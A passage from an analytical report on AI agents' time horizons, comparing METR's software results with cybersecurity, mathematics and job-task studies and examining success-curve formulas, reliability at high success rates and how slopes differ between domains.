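| AISI, cybersecurity | Tasks of up to 12 hours; experts timed on over a third, estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Holmes and Schmitt, mathematics | 50 problems; the five fastest recorded solvers of each | 4.3 hours at 50% (GPT-5.4) | About 75 days |

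The first two rows can't belong to one trend. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would take almost five doublings in about eight months. That is a doubling every seven weeks or so, far faster than either study found. On Lyptus's trend, the best models of mid-2025 would have had a horizon of roughly 70 minutes, more than ten times Peters's figure.

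Much of this difference probably comes from how the two studies timed people. Peters used "first blood" times from hacking contests, which record how long the fastest team took to solve each problem. A typical expert would need longer, so these times understate the tasks' length. In a reply to a commenter, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why the cyber horizons were so much lower than METR's software horizons. Models also got only one attempt at each task, which Peters lists as a limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

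AISI also estimated the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons over nearly the same period, which allows a closer comparison with coding. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software and 4.7 for cybersecurity. Leaving out any single model keeps the cybersecurity estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that the two fields have moved at a similar pace, though they overlap because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. The pace was also measured over a short period, and just three months earlier AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

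Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could no longer measure how much better, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, so its horizons understate what the models can do with more tokens. It says that without this limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Lyptus used a limit of two million tokens for its three-hour figure.

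The mathematics trend is the fastest in the table. The best 50% horizon on Project Euler rose from 0.09 hours with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.28 hours with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, a 47-fold increase. That fits METR's 2025 estimate of about three months per doubling for contest mathematics. However, the trend is based on only seven models, and at most four of the 50 problems take people longer than the best models' horizons.

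The Project Euler horizons depend heavily on the choice of solvers. The website records the time from a problem's publication to each person's first correct answer, so a slow time may only mean that the person started late. Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers to reduce this effect. GPT-5.4's horizon would be 2.7 hours with only the fastest solver and 107 hours with the fifty fastest.

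This choice also changes how models compare. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reach 2.7 hours when task length is based on the fastest solver's time, but with fifty solvers Opus 4.6 reaches 37.5 hours, about a third of GPT-5.4's figure. An error that multiplied every task's length by the same factor would have kept the two models level, so the doubling time may also depend on the choice of solvers. The 75-day figure is therefore less secure than its agreement with the 2025 estimate suggests.

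The human completion times in *WeirdML time horizons*, a study of machine learning tasks, are even less reliable. Language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help, and the author acknowledges that the whole analysis depends on those guesses.

Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in three of these fields, which makes it useful for checking METR's 2025 findings. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, 3.4 hours on Project Euler and about three hours in cybersecurity. METR found a similar spread among software and reasoning benchmarks in 2025, and the software and mathematics figures are uncertain enough that their ranges overlap. Doubling times in both newer fields, from 2.5 to 5.7 months in recent years, also match the earlier range. The 2025 findings have therefore held for technical problems with checkable answers, the kind of work they already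 covered best.

Evidence from work inside AI companies fits less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). If a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours and β is 0.6, METR's shortcut gives a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours, roughly an eleventh of the 27 hours METR reported for public models in the same month.

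Part of that gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect researchers who know the company's code, the 5- to 18-fold difference in time that METR found between contractors and maintainers could alone account for a factor of eleven.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmarks are the real problem. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. METR hadn't tested the models in question, so these ratios depend on a conversion from a general index of AI ability. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. This is harder to explain by human familiarity with the work, which would shift the horizons without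 slowing their growth.

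## Why success curves look alike, and what that hides about high reliability

Each horizon on these charts comes from a success curve, and the curves have much the same falling S-shape for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. They would look alike even if agents failed for different reasons in each domain, so the similarity doesn't show that the reasons are the same. If they were the same, we could learn a lot about how often a web-browsing agent fails from a curve measured on coding tasks.

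### An S-shape from almost any data

Much of the resemblance comes from METR's method, which fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. A logistic curve is S-shaped whatever the results are, and the data determine only its position and steepness. For WebArena and OSWorld, METR assumed the steepness too, so its computer-use curves don't show that success falls with task length the way it does for coding.

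The horizontal axis also makes the curves look alike. Each step along it multiplies human time by the same amount, so task lengths that differ by a factor of 10,000 fit on one chart. A success rate that falls from near 100% to near zero over such a range will usually have a flat part, a fall and another flat part. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, drew an exponential decay curve through METR's results for six agents. This curve is steepest at the start on an ordinary axis, but looks like an S on METR's. Ord found that it fits the results roughly as well as the logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others.

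METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the standard logistic curve with about ten alternatives, including some with no fixed formula, by how well each predicts an agent's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Several alternatives did about as well as the standard curve, and the best was a logistic with a single slope shared by all the models. The data clearly show that agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, but they don't establish which formula best describes the decline.

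### Three accounts of the fall

One account treats a task like an exam question. Each agent has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and the log-odds of success depend on the gap between them:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s\,(a - d)$$

Here *s* is how sharply success responds to the gap between ability *a* and difficulty *d*. Suppose difficulty rises by a fixed amount *c* with every doubling of the time *t* a task takes a human, so that *d* = *c* log₂ *t*. The agent's 50% horizon *h* is the task length at which difficulty equals ability, so *a* = *c* log₂ *h*. Substituting both gives log-odds of success of *sc* · log₂(*h*/*t*), which is METR's formula with a success slope β equal to *sc*.

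*BRIDGE* (2026) applies a model of this kind to several benchmarks at once and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. This is good support for the formula as a description, but the formula doesn't represent what happens during a task. Two domains could also share a β by coincidence, if one had a larger *s* and the other a larger *c*.

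Ord's account does describe what happens during a task. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under Ord's formula, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of steps in which any failure ruins the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The formula gives the same success rate whether we divide an hour into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps. Ord preferred it to the logistic partly because it has one adjustable number instead of two.

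The constant-failure formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. The formula fits METR's human contractors less well. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate implies about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than models at repairing their mistakes, or the contractors may have differed in skill, with the stronger ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

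The third account is that the same kind of mixing can happen with tasks. Imagine an agent facing two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard kind and four hours on the easy kind. Its overall 50% horizon is 45 minutes. On three-hour tasks it succeeds 30% of the time, whereas a constant failure rate with a 45-minute half-life would give 6%. The overall chance of failing in the next minute drops from 2.5% at the start to 0.6% after an hour. This drop doesn't mean the agent gets more careful, because its failure rate on each kind of task is constant. Most of the hard attempts have failed by then, so most of those remaining are easy.

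In a more extreme mixture, the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, so the curve falls only because the agent can solve fewer of the longer tasks. GPT-5 partly fit this pattern on tasks of about two hours, where its results were mostly all-or-nothing.

### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

Ord changed position in early 2026 because of an analysis by a blogger, Gus Hamilton. In *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use to describe how long machines and patients survive:

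$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every model. The leading models had values of 0.6 to 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. More capable models failed less throughout a task, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep making random errors. The finding that κ was below 1 for every model persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

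However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve can't show this. The proof covers models in which each task has a hidden difficulty that multiplies its failure rate, with the same spread of difficulties at every length. If β is below 0.69, as METR's average of 0.6 is, failure rates that stay constant, rise or fall within each task can all produce exactly the same logistic curve. A quick check for an agent is whether its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. If β is above 0.69, only a rising failure rate is possible. Hamilton's κ has the same limitation, because it gives only a lower bound on the κ within a task. The two-kinds example above shows how a constant rate can look like a falling one.

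Repeated runs can reveal more, since every run of a task has the same hidden difficulty. Evaluators often report the chance that several attempts all succeed. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains, this is *pⁿ* for *n* independent attempts at a task with success probability *p*. Over many tasks, it also depends on how the successes are spread among them. If an agent has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks, two attempts will both succeed on about 25 of them. If it always solves 50 tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts will succeed on 50.

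Zhao turns this into a test. If *S*(*t*) is the success rate for a single run and *k* is the Weibull shape within each task, then

$$\Pr(\text{both runs succeed}) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

Two runs carry twice the accumulated risk of one. If the failure rate is constant (*k* = 1), doubling a task's length also doubles the risk, so two one-hour runs both succeed as often as a single two-hour run does. If the rate rises, a smaller increase in length doubles the risk. For tasks at an agent's 50% horizon and a β of 0.6, both runs succeed 35% of the time if the rate is constant, 43% if *k* is 2, and 33% if the rate falls as steeply as the curve allows. A falling rate is therefore much harder to distinguish from a constant one than a strongly rising rate is.

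In METR's data, a model's repeated runs on the same task have the same outcome far more often than chance would predict. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates given by the fitted curve. Zhao also cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

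Zhao's own analysis of these runs finds no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. It suggests that the rates rise for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data, but this result doesn't hold up for any of the ten when Zhao uses only tasks with timed human attempts. Runs launched together may also share technical problems, which would make their outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to task difficulty and make failure rates falsely appear to rise.

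All of this also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task consisting of that hour alone. We can't test this assumption with METR's data, because each task has only one length. Zhao proves that if longer tasks are harder from the start, the final successes and failures usually look just like those of an agent whose early steps are unaffected by length. No statistical method can tell the two cases apart from final outcomes alone.

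### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao therefore tested the assumption on an arithmetic task that can be made longer without changing its beginning. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies its current number by an entry from the first list and adds an entry from the second. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version, and a program checks every step. Zhao made 100 problems for each experiment and ran each problem eight times at each length.

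In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. In two further experiments with new problems, the difference for this model was between 9.5 and 14 points. It was 31.5 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that Zhao tested at 48 and 96 steps.

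Longer lists caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B. Doubling their length while asking for the same 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. With the longer lists, asking for 48 values instead of 24 had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more values explained much of the rest. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, and the model's error rate returned to the level of the short task.

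These experiments used two small models and one kind of puzzle, with no tools or web pages, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is for agents. But they show that the assumption can fail badly. An agent may do worse on long tasks because mistakes build up, or because long tasks come with more instructions and material that make every step harder. Splitting up the work could help with the second problem, but someone would have to check the intermediate results. Benchmark designers could distinguish the two causes by using tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

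### From 50% to 99%

For predicting how often an agent succeeds near its 50% horizon, the choice of formula matters little. A logistic curve with a β of 0.6 and a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 differ by no more than three percentage points on tasks between a quarter of the horizon and four times the horizon. But many uses require much higher reliability, and there the formulas disagree. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

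| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon under a constant failure rate and a fifth under the logistic. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon under a constant failure rate, about 1/200 under the logistic and roughly 1/1,200 under the Weibull. The gap between the logistic and the Weibull can be even wider when the curves are fitted to real results. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's in that case.

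METR's data are not enough to tell whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is right. When Hamilton compared the two on 14 models, each fitted better for seven. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing them at very low failure rates, around one in 10,000, would take more than 10,000 tasks.

For the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026, the formulas in the table would give a 99% horizon of 23 minutes under a constant failure rate, 8 minutes under the logistic and 84 seconds under the Weibull. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, models will take 22 months, 28 months or about three years, respectively, to reach 99% success on tasks they now complete half the time.

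The logistic curve has a further weakness at high reliability. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Some of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

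One alternative caps the success rate at 99.5%, because even people sometimes make mistakes on trivial tasks. With that cap and a β of 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/200 of the 50% horizon to about 1/450. There is no 99.9% horizon, because the agent isn't that reliable on tasks of any length.

METR originally estimated that 80% horizons doubled every 213 days and 50% horizons every 212 days. Ord noted that a steadily falling failure rate would explain the match. But METR gets both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, points out that an improvement on tasks at the 20% horizon can lower the estimated 80% horizon. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy and finds that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved but reliability barely did.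 Growth in the 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence that agents have become dependable.

### A typical task or a random one

The term "80% horizon" is also ambiguous. It could mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or the length at which the agent completes 80% of tasks picked at random. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR reports the first when most people need the second, and that this overstates what models can do at 80% success by roughly an order of magnitude.

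Moss reanalyzed METR's results with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, it is as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

At 50% success this spread has no effect, because the hard tasks lower the average as much as the easy ones raise it. At 80%, the hard tasks lower it more. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on typical tasks of some length, and loses 0.9 log-odds each time difficulty doubles. On tasks that are 4.7 times as hard, its success rate is 35%, a loss of 45 points. On tasks that are 4.7 times easier, it is 97%, a gain of 17 points. If all three kinds are equally common, the agent's overall success rate is 71%, so its 80% horizon for random tasks must be shorter than its 80%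 horizon for typical ones.

Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

METR replied that its method already comes close to measuring random tasks. It fits each curve to all runs on all tasks, hard and easy, so variation in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't the horizon for typical tasks, but doubted that it was the horizon for random tasks either.

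A second model of the same data gives little support to the order-of-magnitude claim. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Moss that random tasks are the right target. But Barry's model put recent 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures, not a tenth of them. Barry suspects the difference comes from tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss's model treats those times as exact, so a task with a mistaken estimate looks unusually hard or easy for AI. This inflates the apparent spread in difficulty and lowers the random-task horizon. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap and said 80% estimates depend heavily on a modeler's starting assumptions. METR's 80% horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but Moss's analysis isn't a good reason to divide them by ten.

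The distinction between typical and random tasks is still useful. The success rate on random tasks should matter to someone who gives an agent a different job every day. But if they have it fill in the same form every week, they need the success rate on that form, which could be close to 0% or 100% whatever the average for tasks of that length.

### What a 99% horizon would require

Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. With fewer tasks, even a perfect score couldn't rule out a 1% failure rate with the usual 95% confidence.

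METR's suites are much smaller. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons during 2025. The enlarged suite of January 2026 had 228 tasks of all lengths. Running the same tasks more often can't make up for the shortage, because repeated runs usually have the same result and don't show how an agent handles other kinds of task. Kwa wants the tasks to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the rare situation that makes an agent fail in actual use.

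The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or had the wrong answer marked as correct, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

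## Why the slopes differ between domains

The success slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, but on other kinds of work it ranges from much steeper to almost flat. β also affects the doubling time, because a small improvement moves the 50% point a long way when the success curve is flat. An agent's horizon can then double every few months while its success rate on tasks of any given length hardly changes.

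### Steep and flat benchmarks

In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, β was well above 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, and much lower on questions about videos. METR suspects that the hard programming problems are harder for reasons besides the time they take. A contest problem that takes 40 minutes may depend on an insight that an eight-minute problem doesn't need, and a model without that insight fails however carefully it works.

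On LVBench, the length of a video barely affected how often models answered questions about it correctly. On LongVideoBench, where videos last from eight seconds to an hour, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped by only 10% between the shortest group and the longest. Models usually did worse on its videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

β can also change as models improve. Weak and strong models had about the same β on METR's software tasks, LiveCodeBench and practice versions of the AIME mathematics contest. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, length seemed to matter a lot for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, but little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored much higher. The benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of lengths, so these estimates are noisy.

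Errors in the answer key could produce this pattern. Suppose a strong model solves 99% of short questions and 95% of long ones, a difference of 1.65 log-odds. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions in each group, and the model gets no credit for those, its scores are 89% and 86%. The difference shrinks to 0.33 log-odds, so the measured slope is a fifth of the true one. A weaker model's slope would shrink less, because most of its failures are real. METR proposed an analysis of whether errors in the key explain the low β of one strong model, o3-mini, but had not done it.

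### What an assumed slope does to the trend

METR assumed a β of 0.6 wherever it had only an overall score, and this choice affects how much the estimated horizon grows. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 20 minutes, and one model scores 50% and a later one 80%, a gain of 1.39 log-odds. With the same scores, the horizon would rise from 20 minutes to 99 if β is 0.6, to 45 minutes if β is 1.2, and to more than eight hours if β is 0.3.

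For a benchmark like this one, the error in the doubling time has a simple form. If the true doubling time is *D* and the true slope is β, the assumption produces an apparent doubling time of

$$D_{\text{apparent}} = D \cdot \frac{0.6}{\beta}$$

A benchmark with a β of 1.2 seems to progress twice as fast as it should, and one with a β of 0.3 seems to progress half as fast as it should. Real benchmarks have tasks of different lengths, which makes the error less regular.

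METR checked the assumption on LiveCodeBench, where it could also estimate β from separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. The assumed slope made the trend too steep, as the formula predicts. Because OpenAI's o4-mini had a high overall score, its estimated horizon was much longer than its predecessors', when its true horizon was only somewhat longer.

On GPQA Diamond, the shortcut should instead make the trend too shallow, because β fell below 0.6 for the strongest models and their horizons should therefore be underestimated. METR's write-up describes the two benchmarks as opposite cases, which fits this arithmetic, but it also calls the approximate trend steeper on both. The approximate GPQA trend should not be steeper unless the different set of scores METR used for it outweighed the effect of β.

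The assumed value of β matters most for computer use, because METR had no separate estimate of it for either OSWorld or WebArena. If computer-use horizons appeared to double every four months, the true doubling time could be two months with a β of 0.3 or eight months with a β of 1.2. For this reason, METR put getting task-by-task results for these benchmarks at the top of its list of future experiments.

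### Thousands of job tasks

A much larger set of results shows an even flatter curve of success against task length than most benchmarks do. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had experienced workers rate AI answers on 6,648 job tasks. The "crashing waves" in the title refer to a steep curve, where each improvement moves models suddenly from failure to success on tasks of a certain length. The "rising tides" refer to a flat curve, where each improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length.

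The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened the catalogue for tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. A typical scenario would take a person 2.75 hours, though some would take minutes and others more than a week.

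The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each rater had worked in the occupation for at least six months and scored five models' answers to a scenario on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, and the researchers counted it as a success. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because some participants failed attention checks, gave implausible times or gave every answer the same score.

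This method differs from METR's in almost every respect. The models wrote one answer of up to 700 words, without tools or testing, and people rather than programs judged it. Workers also reported the task lengths themselves, though using only the times they gave before seeing the answers hardly changes the slope.

Overall, workers accepted 60% of the answers. The log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, which is a β of about 0.08 per doubling. At that slope, if a task has a 60% success rate, one that takes humans ten times as long would have a 53.4% success rate. With METR's average β of 0.6, the longer task's success rate would be 17%.

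Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope for 22 groups of occupations, including these:

| Occupations | Answers accepted without edits | β (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.12 (± 0.07) |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.09 (± 0.04) |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.08 (± 0.04) |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.04 (± 0.04) |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 0.02 (± 0.04) |
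| Legal | 49.8% | −0.02 (± 0.12) |

In 11 of the 22 groups, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For some groups, this is mainly because there is too little data. The legal estimate comes from 600 ratings, and its margin of error includes slopes steeper than the overall average. The healthcare estimate comes from more than 5,000 ratings, so its curve really is close to flat.

These slopes are far below METR's cutoff of 0.25. The cutoff is useful because a horizon calculated from such a low slope depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded on about 70% of 1.5-hour job tasks, and extending their curve to 50% gives a horizon of more than 800 hours, compared with about three and a half hours for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks. At 80% success, the horizon is shorter on the job tasks than on the software tasks, and the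 best models never exceeded about five minutes on the job tasks.

### Why the job-task curve is so flat

Most of the difference must come from the form of the tasks or the way people scored them, rather than from their subject matter. Computer and mathematical occupations had a β of 0.09, far closer to the β for management than to the β for METR's software tasks.

Mertens and colleagues tested several possible explanations. They first re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got 0.33 per doubling, about half of METR's own average. Their estimate may be lower because putting models of very different ability on one curve flattens it. A slope of 0.33 is still four times as steep as the job-task slope.

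METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that almost every recent model gets right, and these might have made its curve steeper. But removing the shortest tasks only lowered the slope from 0.33 to 0.30. Random errors in workers' time reports could also have flattened the researchers' own curve. In a simulation that started with METR's slope, matching theirs required reported times that were typically too long or too short by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They also fitted a separate curve to each model, in case mixing the models had hidden steeper slopes, but with few exceptions the individual curves were about as flat.

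They find it more likely that the tasks themselves differ, and they offer a model of how. Suppose a task that takes time *T* has *N* critical steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and that

$$N = N_0 \cdot T^{\gamma}$$

An agent's ability can be modeled as the number of steps it completes before its first fatal error. If the logarithm of that number follows a logistic distribution with spread σ across attempts, and the number of dependent steps in a task grows as its length to the power γ, the success slope is proportional to γ/σ. A task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps when γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many when γ is 0.25. If σ is the same for both kinds of work, the fourfold difference between slopes of 0.33 and 0.08 corresponds to a fourfold difference in γ, such as that between 1 and 0.25.

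The idea is plausible, since debugging a program involves long chains of dependent steps, unlike writing a staff newsletter. But nobody has counted the steps, and a larger σ would also flatten the curve. The study's format may also have shortened the chains. A project that takes a person a week usually involves looking for information, asking colleagues and revising drafts. When the scenario supplies all the information in 150 words and the answer is about a page, much of this work disappears, though the worker may still report that the task takes a week. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't represent tasks that depend on files, software or repeated conversations.

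Human scoring could flatten the curve further. Suppose true success falls from 90% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, but raters in effect toss a coin on a quarter of the answers. The measured rates become 80% and 35%, and the difference in log-odds shrinks by a third. Raters might also miss more errors in answers to long tasks, because those answers take more work to check. That would flatten the curve even more. The study had no independent check on whether accepted answers were correct.

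### Log-odds gained per year

The two slopes together determine how quickly an agent improves on a fixed task. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, the log-odds of success on a task of length *t* after *m* months are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h_0}{t} + \frac{\beta m}{D}$$

The first term is the starting point and doesn't change. The second term grows by 12β/*D* every year, which is β times the number of doublings per year. If the horizon doubles three times a year and β is 0.6, the log-odds rise by 1.8 a year for tasks of any length.

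β was 0.09 for the best models in the MIT survey, slightly higher than for all models. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the length of task these models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every four months in METR's estimate for software since 2024. They also estimated the yearly gain directly, at only 0.41 log-odds.

| Tasks | β | Doubling time | Log-odds gained per year | Success after a year on tasks now at 50% |
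|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | 0.6 | 4 months | 1.8 | 86% |
| MIT's text-based job tasks | 0.09 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 60% |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | About 1 near 50% success | 20 months | About 0.55 | 63% |

The job tasks have the shortest doubling time, but success on them improves the most slowly. At these rates, software agents would take about 15 months to go from 50% to 90% success on a task, while the same gain on the job tasks would take more than five years. Even with the lower β of 0.33 that Mertens and colleagues calculated for METR's data, software agents would gain 1.0 log-odds a year, more than twice the gain on the job tasks.

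The row for Tesla assumes that takeovers are equally likely at every moment. Under that assumption, the log-odds of success fall by almost one for each doubling of trip length near the 50% point, so a small increase in the horizon noticeably raises the success rate. On a progress chart, self-driving seems to improve less than a seventh as fast as the job tasks, but by this calculation a car's chance of finishing a given trip without a takeover rises slightly faster than the success rate on a given job task.

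The reversal occurs because better models raise the success curve, and the horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a fixed success rate. The same rise moves the crossing point much further to the right on a nearly flat curve than on a steep one. In the extreme case, a tiny improvement doubles the horizon an enormous number of times. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

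Their results at stricter standards are another example. If an answer must be at least as good as an average worker's to count as a success, the doubling time falls from 2.7 months to 2.4, and if it must be superior, to 1.6. By this measure, progress is fastest at the highest standard. But the failure rate takes longer to halve at that standard, 3.2–4.5 years compared with 2.2–2.8 years at the lowest. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because the same gain in log-odds removes a smaller share of failures when most attempts fail.

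Comparisons between occupations have the same problem. Newer models improved on older ones by broadly similar amounts in most groups of occupations. If every group gained 0.41 log-odds a year, the difference in slopes alone would make horizons double every 3.4 months in personal care and every 1.2 months in office support. In an occupation with a slope (β) of zero, the success rate would be the same at every task length, so the horizon would be undefined.

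#### Stretching the time scale

The yearly gain in log-odds has another advantage, which is that a systematic error in human times doesn't affect it. If the recorded time is *c* · *t*ᵃ, the recorded slope is β/*a* and the recorded doubling time is *D*/*a*, so the yearly gain is

$$\frac{12\,(\beta/a)}{D/a} = \frac{12\,\beta}{D}$$

The yearly gain in log-odds of success on a fixed set of tasks doesn't depend on *a* or *c*. An *a* of 2.5, roughly the distortion in SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, makes a β of 0.6 look like 0.24, but it also makes the doubling time look 2.5 times shorter. If the true doubling time is 143 days, the gain is 1.5 log-odds a year with or without the distortion. This is expected, because we could measure an agent's progress on a fixed set of tasks without timing any people.

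METR's computer-use result depends less on the assumed β than it seems to. On a benchmark where all tasks are equally long, the assumed β changes the estimated number of doublings but not the gain in log-odds, which is calculated directly from the scores. A doubling time of four months with an assumed β of 0.6 means a gain of about 1.8 log-odds a year (three doublings of 0.6 each), even if the true β is 0.3 or 1.2. The gain is only approximate for OSWorld and WebArena, since their tasks vary in length. But the finding that agents' success on computer-use tasks rose about as fast as their success on software tasks is more reliable than the finding that their horizons doubled at the same rate.

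Even within software, neither slope is constant. Fithian found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, which makes it much easier for models to go from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours. If a field's tasks fall in such a stretch, its doubling time will be short for a while and then lengthen, even if models improve at a steady pace.

#### Scoring errors and mixtures of tasks

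Unreliable scoring can change the yearly gain, although rescaling human time does not. If raters sometimes reject good answers and accept bad ones, success rates change less than true ability does. Some of the difference between 1.8 and 0.41 could therefore come from comparing scores given by programs with scores given by human raters.

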